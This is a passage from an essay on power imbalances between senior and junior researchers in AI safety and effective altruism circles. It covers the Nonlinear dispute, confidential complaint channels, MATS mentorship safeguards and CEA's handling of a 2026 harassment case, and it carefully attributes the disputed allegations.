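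She took her concerns to the shared house he was running, hoping its members would deal with them quietly, as a company's management might. According to Lucretia, he then told prominent AI researchers that she had mental health problems and paid a coach to investigate, and the coach declared him innocent. She says a woman who spoke up for her lost tens of thousands of dollars and had to stop raising money for her business. If that is accurate, others in the house also learned that it was dangerous to support someone who complains.

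She didn't think formal routes were much better. She says a lawsuit can cost up to about $250,000, although some lawyers will work for a share of any payout, and that settlements usually require silence. Her post gives only her side, and because she conceals the man's identity, readers have no reply from him to compare it with.

### The Nonlinear dispute

A dispute about Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, shows how dependence can develop without sexual misconduct. In September 2023, Ben Pace, who had managed an office space for people in the field, published allegations by two former employees, identified by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They had travelled and lived with the three people who ran the organisation. Both said they had received very little cash, had become isolated and feared retaliation if they spoke out. Chloe also said that much of her job was household work and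 that her employers had encouraged her to drive for weeks without a licence. Pace spent 100 to 200 hours investigating, told readers that he had been searching for negative information, and paid each woman $5,000 after publication.

Nonlinear published a rebuttal in December, with an appendix of about 200 pages. It denied having isolated the employees, saying that Chloe's boyfriend lived with the group for two of her five months there and that Alice spent one of her four months with her family. Pace had reported that Chloe's pay was agreed verbally, but Nonlinear said that she had a written contract and that recordings of her interviews show she knew the job included household tasks. It also said that Alice later chose her own pay, at a rate of about $72,000 a year.

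Both sides agree that Chloe received $1,000 a month and that the organisation paid for her housing, food and travel. Nonlinear values the whole package at about $70,000 a year, of which roughly $58,000 came in kind. By those figures, more than 80% of her pay was in benefits that would end the day she left. Several others gave positive reports of working there, but an employee who becomes unhappy under such an arrangement has to find a new home as well as a new job.

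They also disagree about what counts as a threat. Pace published messages from one of the founders to Alice, which he read as a veiled threat to destroy her career for sharing negative information. Nonlinear paraphrases the founder as warning that if the attacks didn't stop, the founder would tell her own side and it would end Alice's career. The organisation says Alice had been spreading damaging falsehoods and that a warning was fairer than replying without one. It sees a double standard when people call a junior person brave for sharing their experience but a senior person vindictive for doing the same. This objection is partly fair, since people need to be able to correct false claims about themselves. But a junior person who hears that speaking will end their career may keep quiet about true grievances as well as false ones.

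*Effective Aspersions*, a critique of Pace's investigation, compares his method to a newspaper spending months collecting negative material about EA from its critics and paying some of them. But one reader who checked the rebuttal against Pace's post noticed that some accusations it quotes differ from what Pace wrote. Refuting those versions wouldn't necessarily refute Pace's actual accusations. After the rebuttal, the two sides still disagreed about how isolated the employees were, what they had agreed about pay and whether their fear was justified.

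### Acting on accusations the accused cannot see

Nonlinear's main complaint about procedure was that Pace published without waiting for its evidence. Pace had interviewed the founders for about three hours, but believed that the former employees had good reason to fear retaliation. Mentorship programs face a similar choice when someone complains in confidence. If a program tells a mentor with four fellows that one of them objected to a remark at a meeting, the mentor can probably guess which one, but a mentor who isn't told can't explain the remark or point out a mistake.

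In remarks quoted by TIME, Wise says she weighs the harm to the accused if the concern is wrong against the harm to others if it is right, and keeps any restrictions as private as possible. Chana, one of the community health team's managers, writes that the team sometimes won't take the steps a person wants if it lacks permission to ask for the other side of the story, and that pursuing justice is not its mission.

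It can be reasonable to act on uncertain evidence. Let C be the harm of acting against an innocent person and H the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than not acting when the probability that the complaint is true exceeds C/(C + H). If permanently removing an innocent mentor does as much harm as failing to act against a guilty one, the threshold is 50%. If pausing an innocent mentor for one cohort does only a ninth as much harm as removing them, and the pause protects fellows equally well in the meantime, the threshold falls to 10%.

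The due-process objection is that this treats unfairness as one more harm to weigh, when people are entitled to answer an accusation before anyone penalises them for it. Private restrictions can also add up. Five programs might each quietly pass over a mentor because of the same report, each thinking this a minor precaution, and together end the person's mentoring career.

Juniors also have an interest in fair treatment of the accused, because many juniors want only a modest remedy. In the discussion of the statement by Zabel and colleagues, one commenter argued that the reaction to Cotton-Barratt was cruel. An anonymous woman replied, agreeing that disproportionate reactions discourage openness. She wrote that she would now never report anything to the community health team and had become careful about what she told friends. Telling complainants in advance what a report could lead to and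 letting them choose how much to disclose would both help, but neither removes the conflict between protecting the complainant's identity and giving the accused enough detail to respond.

### Is the field worse than others?

The women who spoke to TIME argued that misconduct is a particular problem in EA. Wise told the magazine that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations, but found it hard to say how EA compares with the rest of society. EA has no list of members, and some of the people accused had little to do with it. One woman who commented on Bloomberg's article said she had experienced nothing in EA to suggest that it was worse than other communities.

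Complaints alone can't establish how common incidents are. More than 6,000 people attended EA Global conferences in 2022. If one affected person in four complains, 20 complaints represent 80 incidents a year, or about 1.3 per 100 attendees. If one in fifty complains, the same 20 complaints represent 1,000 incidents, or nearly 17 per 100. Attendance is also a poor measure of how many people are involved, and an increase in complaints might only mean that more people trust Wise. Press investigations are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because journalists look for people with something to report.

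Surveys are a better measure of how common misconduct is because they also include people who have nothing to report. In academic science, the US National Academies concluded in a 2018 review that more than half of women faculty and staff, and between 20% and 50% of women students, had encountered sexually harassing conduct. Sexist hostility was much more common than sexual advances. No comparable survey of junior AI safety researchers appears to exist. Comparing the academic percentages with Wise's complaints would be misleading, because the surveys count behaviour that few people would ever report.

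The same review listed dependence on advisers and mentors among the reasons people in academia stay silent, along with rumours that spread within a specialism. Both also apply in AI safety, so the field shares this basic problem with academia. But a student at an American university can complain to an office outside the research group, and is less likely to live among the supervisor's friends. Reporting is therefore plausibly riskier for the person reporting in parts of the Bay Area AI scene than in a typical university department, though this isn't evidence of how often misconduct happens.

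AbsurdlyMax (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem* that the comparison is irrelevant, because EA sets out to do as much good as it can and shouldn't settle for being as good as an average community. The post appeared in February, shortly after an account of sexual harassment at CEA. This is a convincing reason to act on known cases whatever the rate elsewhere. A reliable rate would still help someone choosing between a fellowship and a doctorate, and programs that want to know whether their safeguards reduce harm.

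## Safeguards in mentorship programs and complaint channels

A fellow who is struggling may want help from someone who won't tell their mentor. Mentorship programs and community bodies have hired people to provide this help, and some have also tried to limit mentors' power over selection and references. Most public information about these safeguards comes from the organisations that run them, and little of it shows what happens when a junior researcher accuses a senior one.

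### The case for an air gap

Kidd (2022) argued in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* that people who support someone should not share what they learn with the people who evaluate that person. An evaluator, such as an employer or grantmaker, looks for flaws and wants all the information available. A supporter, such as a counsellor, can usually help more if the person admits unflattering things. Without a barrier, someone with a drug problem may avoid treatment for fear that their employer will find out. The employer could promise not to punish honesty, but Kidd thought such promises were hard to enforce convincingly. Kidd made an exception for information that might prevent harm to others.

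Even a small risk that an evaluator will find out can deter people from asking for help. Asking is worthwhile only if the benefit of the help is greater than the damage a leak would do multiplied by the chance of one. If a leak would do ten times as much harm as the help does good, a 10% chance of one cancels the benefit. People may therefore mention bad sleep, but not a breakdown, to a supporter who is discreet most of the time.

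One commenter, calebp, replied that evaluation in EA is often not adversarial, and that many applicants tell funders and hiring managers a great deal to help them decide well. Linsefors used to do this but had stopped, because funders can't absorb every relevant detail and, in Linsefors's experience, applicants get no chance to correct a misunderstanding. Linsefors would now keep quiet about a personal problem that might worry a funder but, for complicated reasons, wouldn't affect the work. This answers calebp well, because it gives even an honest applicant with a well-meaning funder a reason to withhold information.

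Another commenter, Linch, noted that managers everywhere both support and evaluate their staff. Kidd, who had to do both as a manager, thought staff should also have someone else to go to. Mentors likewise help fellows they will later assess. A program can let them keep doing so and still give fellows a second person to talk to.

### Support staff at MATS

By summer 2023, MATS had a Scholar Support team of five coaches who helped scholars with planning, productivity and communication. The coaches kept this help separate from evaluators, including mentors, because MATS hoped this would make scholars more willing to reveal problems. Of the 60 scholars, 49 met a coach at least once, and ten scholars used half of the coaching hours. A separate Community Manager offered emotional support and dealt with conflicts, including those between scholars and their mentors.

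Rocket and colleagues report that 67% of scholars met the Community Manager just once in Winter 2023-24, while a small number met him often. The median scholar gained no productive hours from this support but reported a 5% improvement in wellbeing. Several scholars who hardly used it were glad it existed. Since people also came for help with burnout or social events, these figures don't show how many had a complaint about a mentor, or what happened to those who did.

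MATS has since expanded this work. In January 2026, it told applicants that fellows would have full-time Community Managers as well as a research manager, and by November it had a Community Team with staff in the United States and Britain.

### What research managers tell mentors

The old Scholar Support coaches at MATS usually met with scholars and the program's leaders but not with mentors, so a scholar could admit to a coach that they had lost faith in a project without their mentor hearing of it. Scholars had less protection from the leaders, who met with the coaches and also decided on extensions. Two scholars with the same mentor might also see different coaches, in which case nobody would notice that they had the same difficulty.

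In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each scholar mentored by Ethan Perez to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and then send Perez a report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins. MATS made this its main form of support that winter and called it research management. Of the 56 scholars who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

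Research managers can make it easier for juniors to speak up. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback that scholars passed on through a research manager. If three fellows say that their mentor dismisses questions, their research manager can raise the problem without naming any of them.

But another mentor valued the updates as a check on anything a scholar "doesn't say directly to me". A scholar who knows that mentors use the updates this way might freely mention a bug but hide exhaustion, an application to another program or doubts about the mentor's whole agenda. Some scholars did confide in their research managers, and one particularly valued having someone safe to talk to.

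Fellows are better protected when information reaches their mentor only with their consent than when a manager decides what to share. When MATS planned the change in 2023, it intended staff to summarise information for mentors "with scholar consent". A research manager who worked in London in 2025 describes a looser practice in *About my Job*: the manager summarised meeting notes for mentors after removing anything sensitive. This manager considered scholars the core responsibility and was probably careful. But a manager may see two unproductive weeks as ordinary news, while a fellow about to apply for an extension would much rather keep them private.

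MATS does not appear to have published a current consent rule, though it may have an internal one. One reader of the winter retrospective suggested that research managers gradually help fellows write their own reports, to teach them to manage a relationship with a mentor. That would also let fellows choose what to include.

Research managers may have divided loyalties as well. According to MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, they also support mentors in managing people. On other fellowships, they may be junior researchers themselves. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends three-month posts as research managers to people who have done some research but haven't found a full-time job. Someone in that position may soon want work from the same mentors, and has little reason to confront them on a fellow's behalf. Fellows would probably do better to take serious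 conflicts to a Community Manager, provided the manager doesn't report to mentors.

### Checks on mentors

MATS has also tried to limit favouritism. In Winter 2023-24, one mentor told MATS that they knew at least one applicant personally. MATS asked the mentor to follow a structured process, so the mentor scored applicants in a spreadsheet and combined the scores. The mentor found this slow and not very useful. The process also relied on the mentor to disclose the conflict and then fairly score someone they knew. Central review has since reduced the room for favouritism early in selection, but not in mentors' final rankings.

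After that winter, MATS planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors and make the program accountable to more people. For Winter 2024-25, it described the result as a "chain of trust" in which MATS selects advisers, advisers select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often choose their projects, with MATS staff involved throughout. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private so that they could rate prospective mentors honestly, without fear of backlash. If established researchers need this protection to criticise one another, fellows surely need it more. One reader objected that anonymous review has a poor record in science, and MATS later named some of the advisers.

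Advisers may know a mentor's research well without knowing how the mentor treats junior people. MATS, however, uses feedback from past scholars. It accepted every prospective mentor in Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026, so it could replace most mentors who treated fellows badly. Replacing a famous mentor whose presence helps attract funding would be harder.

MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of December 2025, describes two ways for fellows to complain. They can send feedback to the executives, anonymously if they wish, or use a form that only the board can read. The executives also approve extensions, usually deferring to mentors, and anonymous feedback may be easy to trace in a small stream. By November 2026, the board included the director of the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a MATS donor, so a fellow who hopes for a Longview grant might hesitate to use the form.

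MATS does not appear to have published a code of conduct for mentors or a procedure for removing a mentor. It may have both, since drafting internal policies was one of the London research manager's tasks. For comparison, the *Code of Conduct* (2022) of Math Alliance, a mentoring community in mathematics, tells members to be conscious of the "stark power differentials" between mentors and scholars. It also warns that fear of retaliation can make it hard to refuse unwelcome advances or report violations. A fellow can cite a public rule like this in a complaint, but can't learn from it who will act on the complaint.

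### CEA's community health team

Junior researchers can also take a problem outside their program, for instance to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In 2022, Julia Wise published short summaries of all 19 cases of interpersonal harm that the team had handled during roughly 2021. The team's responses ranged from strong action to little or none. In one case, the team advised a local group about a person whom many people had reported for making them uncomfortable at events. The person was no longer attending, and the group now had a plan in case they wanted to return.

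Wise first discusses the options with the person who complained and asks whether she may speak to the accused. If that person agrees, she tells the accused about the complaint and asks for their side. The two usually agree on the basic facts but interpret them differently, and some cases end in apologies.

If the answer is no, Wise may still act. In a composite example she gave, several people had described a man as pushy or intimidating, and all of them wanted to stay anonymous. She refused him entry to CEA's events and told him she couldn't explain the details, which is open to the due-process objection. Some universities will break confidentiality to protect others, but Wise won't, because she thinks people would stop coming to her. So she sometimes hears about alarming behaviour and can do very little, though she keeps minor complaints in mind in case the person does it again.

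The team can exclude a mentor from CEA's conferences and advise organisations that ask, but it has no evident power to make an independent program drop someone. It also does some preventive work. CEA's *Our writing & resources* lists 2023 guidance on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and on ways to escalate concerns.

Kidd had cited the team as an example of confidential support, and Linsefors replied that it was not at all isolated from funders. Linsefors had a May 2021 email in which Wise explained that people sometimes asked for her impressions of someone they were considering funding, which made it hard to keep complaints made to CEA separate from what funders heard. Linsefors argued that reporting a conflict nearly always makes everyone involved look at least slightly bad, and did not feel safe talking to someone who was also an evaluator.

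Wise answered that she would keep specific confidences, such as those about addiction or failure at work. But if a funder asked about someone who had confided in her, she would probably say in general terms how excited she was about funding them. She wasn't sure she had ever based such advice on what people had told her about themselves, and thought she should develop a clearer policy.

Wise's answer keeps the details of a confidence private, but it doesn't protect the person's funding. A funder who hears only that she is unenthusiastic may reject the application, and the applicant can't correct an impression they never hear about. Even if this never happened, people who believed it could had reason not to confide in her.

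The team updated its confidentiality policy in 2024, and Wise's account of the team's work now has a note saying that parts of the account are out of date. The exchange with Linsefors therefore isn't evidence of what the team does today. Before giving any details, a fellow can ask whether the team advises funders and what it would tell them.

Any complaints team has to do some evaluation, because investigating a complaint means judging the accused, and protecting other people may mean warning an employer. But the team could warn funders about misconduct it has examined while refusing to share its impressions of anyone who has come to it for help. This would answer most of Linsefors's objection.

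### The 2026 account of harassment at CEA

CEA's own handling of a complaint came under scrutiny in February 2026 in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026), which describes the author's experience as an employee there. The case involved colleagues, not a mentor and mentee. In November 2024, a colleague Fran calls Riley sent a document about her to several people, including the chief executive and human resources (HR) staff. The document contained a sexualised description of a rape she had suffered outside work and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it.

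Fran learned of the document only because one recipient told her informally, asking her not to tell HR. She contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it not to get involved in an HR issue. She heard nothing for nine months, then filed a formal complaint.

In October 2025, external lawyers concluded that the conduct was harassment, though CEA's own legal team had conducted the interviews. CEA issued a no-contact order but still expected the two to share an office and attend the same events. Fran resigned and appealed to the board. A second external investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010 and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator also criticised CEA for not letting Fran see the document before the first decision.

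CEA then began a process that led to Riley's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a new policy on professional and personal interactions. The chief executive sent Fran a written apology, and CEA agreed to a settlement that left her free to speak. Fran doesn't know whether the second investigation or her plan to write publicly led CEA to change its response.

The chief executive also apologised publicly and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes. He said Riley had submitted the document as a complaint about a colleague, and that staff had focused on that complaint and failed to investigate the parts about Fran. He said CEA should have started an investigation without waiting for her. Fran was not convinced by this explanation, because Riley had sent the document to people outside HR. She also pointed out that she would never have learned of the document through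 CEA's formal process.

Fran thinks CEA's policies were already clear enough, and that the failure was that people read the document and did nothing. If she understands the community health team's role correctly, a team inside an organisation may be unable to help with complaints about that organisation. A Community Manager at a mentorship program could face the same obstacle if a fellow accused one of the program's leaders, and would need someone independent to refer the fellow to.

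### Standard mentor evaluations

Complaint channels can't do much about a vague or unfair reference. Some employers suggested to MATS a standard evaluation that would cover qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This could make references fairer, because all mentors would answer the same questions and a fellow with a reserved mentor would be at less of a disadvantage against one whose mentor praises everybody.

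However, a common form won't make mentors apply the same standards. In Summer 2023, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a scholar's continued research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars. If employers saw scores like these, they would learn little about most people, while a score below 7 would single out about one scholar in seventeen. In Winter 2023-24, mentors at leading AI companies rated their scholars' commitment to reducing AI risk at 7.3 on average, compared with 8.0 among other mentors. A reply on behalf of MATS suggested that the company mentors were stricter, had less committed scholars, or both, but an employer who saw only the scores couldn't tell which.

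A form would also make it easier to pass on one mentor's opinion. A fellow who has fallen out with a mentor may now find another referee, but if every employer expects the form, leaving it out will look suspicious. Programs could reduce this risk by letting fellows read and respond to the evaluation, and by adding a second rating. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error. MATS already uses double-blind reviews of fellows' work in its extension decisions, and could also send those reviews to employers.

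| Safeguard | Power it limits | Who runs it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Manager | Mentor's control over access to help | Program | Complaints about the program's own leaders |
| Research manager | Mentor's control over the working relationship | Program | Fellows hide what mentors might read |
| Structured scoring of applicants | Favouritism in selection | Mentor, at the program's request | Undisclosed friendships |
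| Advisers on mentor selection | Program's and mentors' control over who mentors | Program | Advisers may not know how mentors treat juniors |
| Board-only form | Executives' control over complaints | Program's board | Board members may also be funders |
| CEA's community health team | Senior people's access to events and influence | CEA | Independent programs, and possibly CEA itself |
| Standard evaluation | Arbitrary references | Program and mentor | One mentor's rating may carry more weight |

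Applicants can ask about these arrangements before they accept a place at MATS, SPAR, Astra, LASR Labs in London, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge or the Anthropic Fellows Program. They might ask who reads a research manager's notes, and whether the person who hears complaints also has a say in extensions. They might also ask whether fellows can change mentors without losing their place, since that option makes them less dependent on any one mentor. MATS occasionally let scholars switch streams in Summer 2023, so this is at least sometimes feasible.
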